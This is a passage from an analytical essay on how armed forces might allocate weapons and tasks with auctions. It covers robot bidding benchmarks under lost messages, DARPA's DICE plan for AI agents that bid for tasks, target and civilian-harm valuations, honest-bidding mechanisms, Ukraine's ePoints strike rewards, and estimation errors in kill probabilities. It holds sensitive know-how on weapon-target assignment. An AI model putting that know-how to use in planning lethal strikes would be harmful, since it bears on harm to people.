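Many of the auctions performed similarly when communication was perfect, but they deteriorated in different ways as links got worse, so the best choice depended on how reliable the links were. Otte and colleagues also found that repeating the names of earlier winners in later rounds is a simple way to improve auctions with several rounds, because it gives a unit that missed the first announcement another chance to hear it.

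For auctions without an auctioneer, the most detailed figures come from the benchmark by Lott and Honary. In one experiment, four simulated robots had to divide ten locations among themselves before setting off. The researchers ran 100 trials with perfect communication and 100 in which each message had a 50 per cent chance of getting lost. They counted how often the robots reached a complete plan without conflicts, and how often that plan then stayed the same for more than ten rounds:

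| Method | Complete plan, no loss | Stable plan, no loss | Complete plan, half lost | Stable plan, half lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous bundle auction | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Performance Impact (robots compare how much each task adds to their routes) | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Genetic search (robots evolve and share whole team plans) | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Hybrid (robots predict their teammates' choices and use messages to correct them) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
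| Shared matching (every robot solves the whole problem itself) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The auction nearly always worked with perfect links but rarely produced a lasting plan with bad ones. The two methods that never failed need less negotiation, because each robot works out what the others will do. But the experiment suited them, because all the robots started with the same correct list of positions and locations. The shared matching method therefore needed no messages and couldn't be hurt by losing them.

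The method did less well in a second experiment, in which the robots moved and had to report their progress over bad links. Robots using shared matching made an average of 1.7 duplicate visits per ten-location mission. Units in a war would start with even less information in common, since the jet and the ship have different sensors and know about different targets.

The auction also did better in the moving missions than the table suggests. Averaged over the conditions with poor communication, the busiest robot travelled 26.9 steps under the bundle auction and 24.5 under the best method, about 10 per cent fewer. A mission ended only when the robots had visited every location, so disagreements made them take longer and travel further but never left a location unvisited. A robot can also turn back if it learns on the way that a teammate has already visited its destination, which a rocket in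 flight usually can't do.

Auctions also used the most messages of the methods in the benchmark. Robots using the single-task auction sent 5.2 messages for each step the team moved, compared with 3.7 for the bundle auction and 2.1 for shared matching. This weakens the argument for auctions where transmissions give away positions.

Planning less far ahead can make the bundle auction sturdier. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, a 2026 study, found that with perfect communication, robots travelled the least in total when each could hold 12 tasks on its list. With lost messages, the best length was two, and keeping lists of 12 made total travel about 14 per cent longer and the busiest robot's route 30 per cent longer. The rule for giving up tasks is a likely reason, because one late message about an early task can cancel all the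 tasks after it on a robot's list.

Short lists also reduce computing time. In Lott and Honary's tests with 50 locations and perfect links, agreeing on the full plan in advance took a median of 310 seconds of computation. During a moving mission, with at most two locations on each list, computation took about a quarter of a second in total. But a unit with a short list may use its last rocket on the second target without considering the third.

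Bidding may be the wrong method when almost no messages get through. *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for that case, developed with funding from the US Air Force and Navy. Commanders could also agree before the mission which unit takes which kind of target if the radios fail.

### DARPA's plan for 100,000 agents

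DARPA wants to try coordination without a centre on a much larger scale. In June 2026 it asked for research proposals in the Information Processing Techniques Office's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026). The bidders for tasks would be AI agents, which are programs built on models such as large language models that can plan and use other software. Several could run on one vehicle. For example, a drone might carry one agent for navigation, another for perception and a third for its radio network.

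DARPA objects to central control partly because it creates a single point of failure. It also argues that a central AI planner can track only a limited amount of information, so a mission can become too complex for it, and that an enemy who takes over the planner can spread errors to every other agent. DARPA still expects central control to work better for some tasks with well-defined steps.

One candidate approach in the solicitation is an auction in which the bidders also divide up the mission. A person gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach, and they pass it on. Each agent that receives it has three options:

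- forward the mission unchanged, because it has nothing to contribute
- bid to do one part, and broadcast the rest for others to bid on
- offer to do all of what remains

Bids can include a cost, and the agents use some form of consensus to choose among them. A new agent can join by bidding on any task that is still open. If an agent fails, the others auction its task again without changing the rest of the plan.

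This resembles Smith's contract net, where a contractor could split its task and become the manager for the pieces. In DARPA's version, no manager has to divide the mission first, but the order of the bids can shape the plan. Suppose the mission is to follow and destroy the launcher. In the earlier example, the battery and the drone had a 72 per cent chance of success, and the ship and the satellite had 57 per cent. If the satellite's agent is the first to claim the job of following the launcher, only the ship can use the satellite's coordinates, and the agents may settle for the worse pair. To avoid this, they would have to compare several ways of dividing the mission, which takes more messages.

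Auctioning a failed agent's task again raises the same problem as a lost acknowledgement. When the battery's agent stops responding, the other agents may be unable to detect whether the battery has been destroyed or its radio is jammed. A destroyed battery needs a replacement, but if the battery is only jammed and is about to fire, assigning a replacement leads to a second strike.

The solicitation sets targets for three phases, all of them in simulation:

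| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages in a mission | Growth allowed in messages for replanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | With the square of the number of agents (n²) |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | Slightly faster than the number of agents (n log n) |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | In proportion to the number of agents (n) |

Total messages rise 200-fold, but the average stays at ten per agent in every phase. That average allows little repeated bidding, and DARPA notes that a naive version of its auction would need several rounds. An exchange like the one in Distributed Marginal Return, where every list must reach every unit, would fit only the first limit on growth. With 100,000 agents, one round would involve about 10 billion deliveries.

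DARPA also invites quite different methods, including reinforcement learning and temporary leaders whom the agents elect. An elected leader would again be a central coordinator of sorts, but the agents could replace it if it were lost.

In the first phase, the research teams have to beat a centrally controlled system built by a separate test team. This is a better test than comparing distributed methods only with each other, provided the central system is strong. In the later phases the teams compete against one another, so those results will show which decentralised design is best, but not whether any of them still beats a central system. Proposals were due in August 2026, and DARPA told applicants to budget for a start in February 2027, so the programme has no results yet.

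## Who sets the values, and whether bidders report them honestly

All the methods for assigning weapons start from target values that somebody else has supplied. In the example with weapons A, B and C, target 1 was worth 10 points and target 2 was worth 6. Keeping target 1 at 10 and varying target 2 gives these best assignments:

| Value of target 2 | Sent to target 1 | Sent to target 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
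| Below 1.2 | A, B and C | Nothing |
| 1.2 to 5 | A and C | B |
| 5 to 20 | B and C | A |
| 20 to about 167 | C | A and B |
| Above about 167 | Nothing | A, B and C |

If an officer lowers the value of target 2 from 6 to 4, weapon A, the most effective, moves to the other target, even though the kill probabilities and the algorithm stay the same. Any value between 5 and 20 gives the same assignment. Staff could run this kind of check in advance to find out which values are worth arguing about.

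In this table only the ratio of the two values matters, so 100 and 60 would give the same result as 10 and 6. When weapons have a cost, the size of the values matters too. With rockets that cost 0.5 points each and hit 80 per cent of the time, the software fired two at a launcher worth 10, because a third would have added only 0.32 points. If the staff double every target value but not the cost of rockets, the third rocket adds 0.64 and the software fires it. The software can therefore use more ammunition when values are inflated, even if everyone inflates them equally.

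### Where the numbers come from

A commander sets an operation's goals, and staff turn them into lists of targets. Doctrine, the published guidance on how a force fights, describes which kinds of target usually matter most. Much of this guidance is in words or rankings, but the formula needs numbers.

A ranking of targets isn't enough to determine the best assignment. If a list puts target 1 above target 2, target 2 could be worth anything from 0 to 10, and which of three assignments is best depends on that value. Somebody has to decide how much more target 1 is worth. That may be the commander, a staff officer in a hurry, or a programmer who set the default values.

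*Market Based Adaptive Resource Allocation for Distributed Rescue Teams* (Airy, Mullen and Yen, 2009) gives an example from a hurricane. A helicopter is delivering food, a task worth 300 points, when a rescue worth 500 comes up and the auction reassigns the helicopter to it. If somebody had valued the food delivery at 600, the helicopter would have kept delivering food. The researchers call setting such values "a delicate topic" that can raise moral concerns. They suggest formal methods to draw out an organisation's values, but in their own tests they assume that the numbers reflect the priorities.

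Two services may also lack the common scale that DARPA found missing. Army officers may value a launcher by the danger to their brigade, while naval officers may value a coastal radar by the danger to their ships. One fix is to give each service the same 100 points to spread over its own targets, but this can favour the service with fewer targets. If the Navy has two targets and the Army has 20, an even spread gives each naval target 50 points and each Army target 5, so the software would heavily favour the Navy's targets even if all 22 were equally important.

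### Civilians in the calculation

The weapon-target assignment formula has no term for people who live near the target. Designers can leave them out, count expected deaths among them against a strike's value, or limit the expected deaths allowed per strike.

Suppose the launcher is parked beside a village. A large bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it and would be expected to kill three civilians. A small missile has a 60 per cent chance, with 0.2 expected deaths. The software would choose as follows:

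| How the software counts civilian deaths | Launcher worth 10 | Launcher worth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | Bomb (9 against 6) | Bomb (90 against 60) |
| A cost of 2 points per expected death | Missile (5.6 against 3) | Bomb (84 against 59.6) |
| A limit of one expected death per strike | Missile | Missile |

If the software subtracts points for each civilian death, the village's protection depends on the value assigned to the launcher. An officer who raises that value to get a faster strike also raises the number of deaths the software will allow, perhaps without realising it. Someone also has to decide openly that a civilian's life is worth 2 points, and few officers would want to sign that decision.

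A limit holds however valuable the target is, but below the limit the software treats a strike with 0.9 expected deaths like one with none. Ten strikes with 0.9 expected deaths each would be expected to kill nine people, although each was within the limit. A designer could penalize expected deaths below the limit and also cap the total across strikes. Even that wouldn't settle whether a particular strike is lawful. Under the law of war, that depends on whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

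The cost and the limit both depend on the estimate of deaths. If a planner enters 0.2 for a house full of people, neither works.

### Why a bidder might shade its bid

Even if the services agree on target values, the software still depends on bidders' reports of their own costs and chances of success. In an earlier example, the battery could strike the launcher at a cost of 4 points and the jet at a cost of 6. If the battery's officers bid 7 because they want to save their rockets for their own brigade, the jet gets the task, and the strike costs the force 2 points more than necessary.

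A service may also exaggerate its bids to win missions, because an aircraft that rarely gets one is hard to justify in the next budget. If the jet's staff bid 3 for that reason, they win the task from the battery, and the force again loses 2 points. Requesters can exaggerate too, by describing a routine target as urgent.

Bidders can skew their reports without lying outright. The ship's officers might reasonably rate the harm of leaving a convoy uncovered anywhere from 5 to 15, and they can pick the end of the range that suits them.

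No public record shows services misreporting values to bidding software, but the military systems described so far have produced little public data. Colleagues on one project can mislead each other, as the Cassini instrument teams did when they hid leftover resources before their exchange gave them a reason to trade. Airy and colleagues assume that bids are truthful, as do most engineers who design these auctions.

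### A payment that rewards honesty

Economists have a standard solution, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The auctioneer chooses the set of bids with the highest total. Each winner then pays for the loss that its presence causes the other bidders:

payment = best total for the others without this bidder − total for the others now

In the earlier auction of bundles, the army unit bid 10 points for a radar and a radio channel together, the ship bid 6 for the channel, and an air base bid 3 for the radar. The army unit wins. Without it, the ship and the air base would have received 9 points of value between them. They now receive none, so the army unit pays 9 points and is 1 point better off.

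If the army unit bids 20, it still pays 9. If it bids 8, it loses the bundle and the 1-point gain. If the bundle is worth only 8 to the unit, an honest bid correctly loses, while a false bid of 10 would win the bundle at a price of 9, 1 point more than it is worth.

The same reasoning works for any number of bidders and items:

profit = own true value + total for the others now − best total for the others without this bidder

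A bidder can't change the last term. The other two add up to the total value of the assignment, which the auctioneer maximises when the bid is honest. An honest bid therefore leads the auctioneer to choose the assignment with the highest payoff for the bidder. Airy and colleagues note that if payments make honesty the best strategy, the auctioneer can still find the best allocation.

Under this rule, the battery does the job at a cost of 4 and is paid 6, the jet's cost. Its officers would lose that gain of 2 if they bid 7 to avoid the work. If the jet's staff bid 3 to win the job, they would receive 4 for work that costs them 6.

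The protection covers only bidders who act alone. Suppose the ship and the air base agree to bid 10 each. Together they beat the army unit, 20 to 10. Without the ship, the best total for the others would be 10. With the ship, the air base still gets 10, so the ship pays nothing. By the same calculation, the air base pays nothing either. Two units that share a headquarters could easily arrange this.

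The reasoning also holds only if the auctioneer finds the true best assignment. A short deadline may force the designer to use an approximate solver, and a bidder can then sometimes do better by misstating its value.

### Bidding without money

A more basic problem for armed forces is that a payment deters exaggeration only if the bidder cares about losing the money. A ship's captain can't keep what the ship earns in an auction. If bids are made in points that are only entries in a program, an army unit can bid a million points without losing anything.

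*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that, without payments, there are few ways to ensure honest reports in a single decision. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that if there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may rank them in any order, a rule under which nobody can gain by lying must let one participant decide alone. Repeated decisions offer more options, because a participant who gets its way can be given less influence over later decisions.

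The usual way to discourage exaggerated bids is to have bidders pay in an artificial currency. Suppose the Army and the Navy share one long-range drone for ten days, and each starts with 10 credits. Every day the higher bidder gets the drone and pays its bid, as in the repeated auction in *Online Resource Sharing* (2025). The credits are worthless outside the auction, but if the Army exaggerates and bids 5 on each of the first two days, it has none left, and the Navy can have the drone for the other eight.

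This gives each service a reason to save its credits for the days that matter most to it. Services still have a reason to bid less than their true value, because a winner pays its own bid and so wants to bid as little as will win. Somebody also has to decide the size of each starting budget, as with the tokens proposed for NASA's offices.

Running out of credits is a serious risk in war. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for converting a mechanism that uses money into one that uses credits. Under this method, once a bidder's remaining credits could fail to cover a payment, the software treats all its later bids as zero. A brigade that had spent freely for a week and then came under attack would get no help. Some designs avoid this by keeping credits in circulation. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) describes systems that redistribute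 the payments after each round and others in which participants pay one another. In the second kind, the ship could earn credits by leaving its convoy and later spend them on air cover.

Credits also work only if bidders care about the future, and a crew that may not survive the night has little reason to save them. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) presents a method whose results approach the ideal allocation as participants become more patient. The shortfall is proportional to 1 − γ, where γ is the weight participants give to the next round compared with this one.

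A quota is simpler because nobody has to judge whether a particular number is true. If each service may mark only 10 of its 100 requests as urgent, a service that marks a routine request uses up a place it may need later. But the quota is too low for a service that really has 20 urgent requests that week, and it would have to be reset whenever the fighting moved.

Audits compare bids with results. A battery that claims an 80 per cent hit rate but hits with only 60 of 100 rockets has to explain the difference. Ten rockets give weaker evidence, because a battery with a true rate of 60 per cent would still hit with at least eight of them about one time in six. Some claims can't be audited. If the ship bids high and therefore stays with the convoy, nobody learns what would have happened if it had left.

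### Telling units to report honestly

An officer might object that the military doesn't need payment rules to keep bidders honest. The jet, the ship and the battery serve under one joint force commander, who can order them to report honestly and punish those who don't. Businesses need such rules because they can't give each other orders.

An order to report honestly works well for facts such as the number of rockets left in a battery, which is easy to check and which few officers would risk a career by lying about. It works less well for judgements, because naval officers who sincerely believe that convoys come first will obey the order and still bid high.

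The commander could have the ship report only facts, such as its position, its fuel and the time it would be away, and have staff set the value of protecting the convoy. This would remove most of the opportunity to distort a bid. But it would give the staff more work and require them to know a good deal about the convoy, when the point of bidding was to use knowledge that only the ship's crew have. That seems acceptable for a few important missions. For hundreds of small ones, the commander would have to rely on standard values and audit the bids that differ most from them.

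Even when ordered to be candid, bidders also have a reason to misreport if promotion or new equipment depends on winning tasks. Ukraine has provided an unusual test of this, because it openly rewards units for results.

### Ukraine's points for verified strikes

The Ukrainian programme, Army of Drones Bonus, is better known as ePoints. It began as a pilot in August 2024, according to Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*. The government sets how many points each kind of result earns, and units choose their targets within their orders. It is a price system rather than an auction, because nobody bids and no algorithm decides who attacks.

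A unit that wants points has to film its attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two videos, typically one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone that shows the result. The unit uploads the videos to DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' shared battlefield software. Analysts in Kyiv decide whether the unit hit or destroyed the target, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The unit spends its points at Brave1 Market, an online shop. A state procurement agency signs the contracts, and the equipment goes directly to the unit, according to Focus' *Уп'ятеро більше мотивації*.

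Both the targets and the equipment have prices. In April 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister and now the defence minister, said that small attack drones cost from 2 points and a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, cost 43, as *Федоров рассказал о "е-баллах" для военных* (2025) reported. Destroying a tank earned 40, or nearly one Vampire. Later figures come from Channel 24's *Гейміфікація війни*, which draws on the New York Times, and from a battalion commander interviewed in UNIAN's *Система Э-баллов в ВСУ*:

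| Result | Points | Reported in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft shot down | 200 | January 2026 |
| Wounded Ukrainian evacuated from the front line | About 120 | January 2026 |
| Russian soldier captured using a drone | 120 | November 2025 |
| Helicopter destroyed | 100 | January 2026 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | April 2025 |
| Tank destroyed, or damaged | 40, or 20 | April 2025 |
| Drone operator killed, or wounded | 25, or 15 | November 2025 |
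| Infantryman killed, or wounded | 12, or 8 | November 2025 |
| Vehicle destroyed, or damaged | 5, or 2 | January 2026 |

The commander's battalion earned 184 points for one helicopter: 100 for the aircraft and 12 for each of the seven people killed in it. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

### What the points changed

The government has repeatedly raised the points a unit earns for killing an infantryman. The figure was 2 or 3 at first, depending on the account, and 6 by April 2025. The ministry doubled the points for personnel in September 2025, Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. Suppose a drone crew can expect either to destroy one tank or to kill five infantrymen in a week. The tank is worth 40 points. If the points for each infantryman rise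 from 6 to 12, the five together go from 30 points to 60, and a crew that wants drones will switch from the tank to the infantrymen.

Shevko reports that some drone teams did follow the early point values, chasing armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Drone commanders argued heatedly at monthly meetings with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and one of those arguments led to the increase to 6 points. In practice, target values are set through argument among people who have seen the effects of the previous values.

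Fedorov said in April 2026 that raising the reward for personnel had "paid off", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). He reported that more than 35,300 Russian soldiers had been killed or seriously wounded in March. But the head of Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was relying on small groups of infantry. Crews would have attacked more infantry even without the higher reward, because those were the targets they could find. About 95 per cent of drone units take part in the scheme, so there are almost none outside it to compare them with.

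The rise in total strikes is also hard to interpret. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). A hit doesn't have to destroy anything, and the points were only one of many things that changed during those months.

A clearer sign is that some infantry units without proper drone teams created them to earn points and get equipment, according to UNIAN, citing the New York Times. Russian tactics explain this less easily. In *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), the analyst Stepanenko said soldiers used to focus on whatever was in front of them and now have a reason to attack barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. She considered the points one of several causes of Ukraine's recent progress.

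Changing what units attack is useful only if the new targets are the right ones. Michael Kofman, a military analyst quoted in the Washington Post's report, said that killing infantry alone would not win the war. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a drone pilot and officer, complained in 2025 that units earned 3.2 points for a skilled drone operator and 12 for an infantryman, although the operator was far more dangerous. He also said that units no longer had an incentive to hunt for air defence systems. The value of a drone operator later rose to 25 points.

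### Criticisms and replies

Crews earn points for results they can film. A member of one drone regiment told Shevko that missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines didn't count, because nobody could film the result. Rafts that Russian troops used to cross rivers also had no point value, according to Channel 24. A crew that chooses targets mainly for their points will neglect targets like these, however much they matter.

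Other complaints concern honesty. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Shevko reports that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet parts of the front. These are individual accounts, and nobody has published figures on how common the behaviour is. But the units belong to one country's forces and answer to one commander-in-chief, so the accounts are a reason to be cautious about relying on orders alone to keep bidders honest.

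Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames the hoarding of intelligence on selfish commanders and says they are a minority. He described two commanders who had destroyed three vehicles together, one of them disputed, and who each insisted that the other take the credit. The programme may still contribute to the problem, because a selfish commander has more to gain from hoarding intelligence when hits earn drones.

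The programme has since begun to reward reconnaissance, which gives units some reason to share what they find. Fedorov has also described a feature that works much like ride-hailing, the comparison American officials use. Aeronaut reported that a unit marks a location on a map and a drone from another unit strikes it.

*Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by two US Army lawyers, argues that the videos can help enforce the law of war because they leave a record that investigators can examine. It also warns that a unit might attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points, or decline to submit footage of a doubtful strike. The reported point values are all rewards, with no deduction for harming civilians, so any protection for civilians has to come from the rules on what units may attack and from the people who review the videos.

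Successful units also earn equipment that helps them succeed again, while poorly equipped ones struggle to catch up. Units in a quiet sector may earn few points in the month before the enemy attacks. The ministry says that points supplement central supply and don't replace it. In many units, only about a fifth of the drones came from the programme in 2025, and one company commander said that waits of six months were demoralising her troops.

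Some people object to the whole idea, and better prices wouldn't answer their objection. Sir Rich Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, was disturbed to see killing come to resemble a computer game, according to Fakti.bg's *British Army Chief Warns of Ukraine*.

### The programme in 2026

Ukraine expanded the scheme again in March 2026, adding snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, along with a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*. In April the ministry announced that killing a drone operator would earn twice as many points as killing an infantryman. The full list of point values is now secret, but NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* still reported 12 points for killing a soldier and 8 for wounding one.

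In August the ministry said that units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year, and that more than 400 units had received about 500,000 items. On 4 December 2026 it set the reward for shooting down a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone at five times the reward for an ordinary Shahed with a piston engine. According to Laichter, the government is meant to raise the reward for tackling a threat, and commanders are meant to choose the equipment that suits their crews.

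The ministry will also use performance data, including data from the points programme, to decide which drones the forces need, according to Glavcom's *Військовим збільшать винагороду в системі єБали за ураження реактивних дронів*. The points set for each type of target therefore affect central purchasing as well. If a type of target earns too few points, units attack it less often and record fewer hits on it, so the drones best suited to it may look less useful than they are.

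## What happens when bids are mistaken or false

Honest bidders can still be wrong. Suppose the battery offers to strike the launcher and bids 8 points, which is 80 per cent of the launcher's value of 10. That bid is correct only if the object is a launcher, the battery has a working rocket, and the 80 per cent is right for that target on that day. If other weapons are firing too, each must also succeed or fail independently of the rest.

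Bidders can build the first two assumptions into the bid. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the object is a launcher and a 95 per cent chance that the rocket is available, the offer is worth

10 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 6.84

A jet crew that had already made these deductions and bid 7 would lose to the battery's bid of 8, even though the jet was the better choice.

### Where kill probabilities come from

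In the United States, many of these estimates come from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), says US commands use the group's tools to estimate which weapons a strike needs, and how many, while limiting the risk to civilians. It reports that the tools supported more than 500 planned strikes in fiscal year 2025.

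Nobody can test every weapon against every target, so analysts usually also rely on computer models. According to a 2005 report by DOT&E, they predict a test's result with a model, run the test and correct the model. They then use it for situations they couldn't test because of cost, time or the lack of a suitable enemy system. Some weapons have too few test results even for that. TWZ's *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile* reports that tests of the US Army's missile had produced too little data for the Pentagon to judge how lethal it is.

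Test results can mislead in combat because a kill probability combines several steps, and combat affects some more than others. Suppose a rocket has a 95 per cent chance of flying properly, a 95 per cent chance of navigating to the right point and a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher once it gets there. Its overall chance of destroying the launcher is 81 per cent. If the enemy jams the satellite signal the rocket navigates by, and its chance of reaching the right point drops to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 26 per cent. The tests of the engine and warhead are still accurate, but the battery's bid overstates the chance of destroying the launcher by a factor of about three. A decoy causes a different error, because the rocket may work perfectly but destroy the wrong target.

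Tests of single weapons also can't show whether a Navy sensor will pass good coordinates to an Army battery. According to DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, the office is helping to coordinate assessments of kill chains that span several services.

Even without an enemy, a small number of test shots gives only a rough estimate of a weapon's kill probability. If the true probability is 0.6, an estimate from 24 firings has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it will often be 10 percentage points too high or too low. Halving that error takes 96 firings, and the missiles are expensive.

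### Why the winning bid is usually too high

Errors of this size don't cancel out when software picks the highest bid, because it tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose ten weapons each have a true kill probability of 0.6, and the estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.75. Against a target worth 10 points, the plan will then show 2.5 points surviving, when the true figure is 4.

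Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It grows with the number of bidders, as this table for equally good weapons shows:

| Bidders | Average winning estimate | Surviving value in the plan | True surviving value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

This is a problem for a marketplace meant to bring in more suppliers. More suppliers are still useful when some are better than others, and the overestimate is then smaller. In a 2007 correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options differ more. If one of the ten weapons had a true kill probability of 0.8, it would win about two-thirds of the time, and the average overestimate would fall from 0.15 to about 0.09.

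The error can lead a commander to send too few weapons. With ten equal weapons, the second-highest estimate averages about 0.70, so adding that weapon appears to remove 0.70 × 2.5, or about 1.7 points. If the software subtracts 2 points for using a weapon, it holds this one back. The weapon would actually remove 0.6 × 4, or 2.4 points, so the software should use it.

A better solver won't correct a wrong bid and may make its effects worse, because it searches more thoroughly for the assignment that looks best, including one that looks best only because the bid is wrong.

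### Correcting the estimates

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar weapons, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance of the true values ÷ (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

If the ten weapons are equally good, their true values don't vary, so k is zero and every estimate becomes 0.6. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the errors, k is one half and an estimate of 0.75 becomes 0.675. Smith and Winkler call such adjustments "disciplined skepticism".

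When all the estimates are equally uncertain, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the same weapon wins. But the commander sees a more realistic forecast and can add a second weapon. The winner can change when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose the average is 0.6 and the true values again have a standard deviation of 0.1. A new missile with few tests has an estimate of 0.80 and an error of 0.2, so k is 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to 0.64. An old rocket has an estimate of 0.72 and an error of only 0.05, so its estimate shrinks to 0.70 and it wins.

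To make the correction, somebody has to decide how much the true values vary and which weapons count as similar. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in online experiments at Meta. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, they warn that such methods are sensitive to these assumptions. Their version lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments, which makes a poor assumption less harmful. The best correction also depends on its purpose, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). A good way to forecast the winner's performance may not be the best way to avoid picking the wrong winner.

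Shrinkage also corrects only random errors. If jamming has cut the kill probability of all ten weapons from 0.6 to 0.2, the average estimate is wrong too, so moving the individual estimates towards it doesn't help.

Only results from the field can reveal that kind of change. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) describes auctions that weigh each bidder's probability of success and cost. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter and Ronen (2013) note that a self-interested bidder will report that it is certain to succeed if the rules let it, so the requester has reason to keep its own record.

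Such a record changes slowly. Suppose the battery hit with 16 of 20 rockets in tests, and jamming has since cut its true hit rate to 20 per cent. If staff add the combat results to the test results, the battery will fire about 20 more rockets before its recorded rate falls to 50 per cent. Giving recent shots more weight makes the record change faster, but it also makes a run of bad luck look like a fault.

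Often nobody sees the result, and the results that people see may not be typical. If 50 of 100 rockets hit, and observers confirm 80 per cent of the hits but only 40 per cent of the misses, the record contains 40 hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 67 per cent instead of 50. Data from Ukraine's points programme has a similar weakness, because crews earn points by uploading successes and have little reason to upload failures.

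Underestimates last even longer because an underestimated weapon rarely wins a task, so nobody finds out that it is better than its record. Commanders could occasionally test it on an unimportant target, though this would waste some shots.

### One fault that defeats every weapon

The weapon-target assignment formula multiplies the weapons' separate chances of missing, which gives a badly wrong answer when they share a weakness.

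Suppose several rockets navigate by the same satellite signal. There is a 25 per cent chance that the enemy is jamming it around the target, in which case they all miss. Otherwise each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the target. Each rocket's overall kill probability is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, so its bid is correct. For a target worth 10 points, the expected surviving value is:

| Rockets fired | If they fail independently | With the shared risk of jamming |
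| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

However many rockets the battery fires, the surviving value can't fall below 2.5.

The assumption of independence also leads to the wrong choice of second weapon. Suppose the jet carries a camera-guided missile with a kill probability of 0.5, whether or not the enemy is jamming. After one rocket, the formula ranks a second rocket above the missile because it calculates that the rocket would leave 1.6 points and the missile 2.0. The second rocket would actually leave 2.8, so the missile is the better choice despite its lower bid.

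Mixing weapons protects less well against map errors. If an error puts the wrong coordinates in the army unit's request, the ship, the jet and the battery all base their bids on them. A camera-guided missile might detect that the target isn't there, but the other weapons will hit the same wrong place, where there may be people. A second sensor that locates the target by a different method would help more than a second weapon.

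Software can handle known shared risks by calculating the result with and without each fault, then averaging the results, weighted by how likely each case is. The table's last column does this for one fault. Ten possible faults produce 1,024 combinations, and each bid has to include the weapon's expected performance in every combination that affects it. The method also covers only faults that somebody has thought of in advance.

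### The Golden Horde flights

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested bombs that share out targets among themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fitted Small Diameter Bombs with radios, processors and seekers that could find a GPS jammer. The bombs chose from a list of approved group behaviours, called "plays", rather than bidding, and followed rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand.

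On the first flight, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 fighter released two bombs. They established communication with each other, detected a jammer that was not the most important target under their rules, and together identified the two targets that were. But the bombs carried the wrong software load, so the new target locations never reached their navigation systems, and both hit a fail-safe point that planners had chosen for such a case. AFRL's principal investigator said he was very pleased with the results, while Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* called the test only a partial success.

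The bombs chose their targets correctly under their rules, but a plan that multiplied separate probabilities would still have been badly wrong. If each bomb had a 10 per cent chance of failing independently of the other, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. Because the same software mistake affected both, one failure made the other almost certain.

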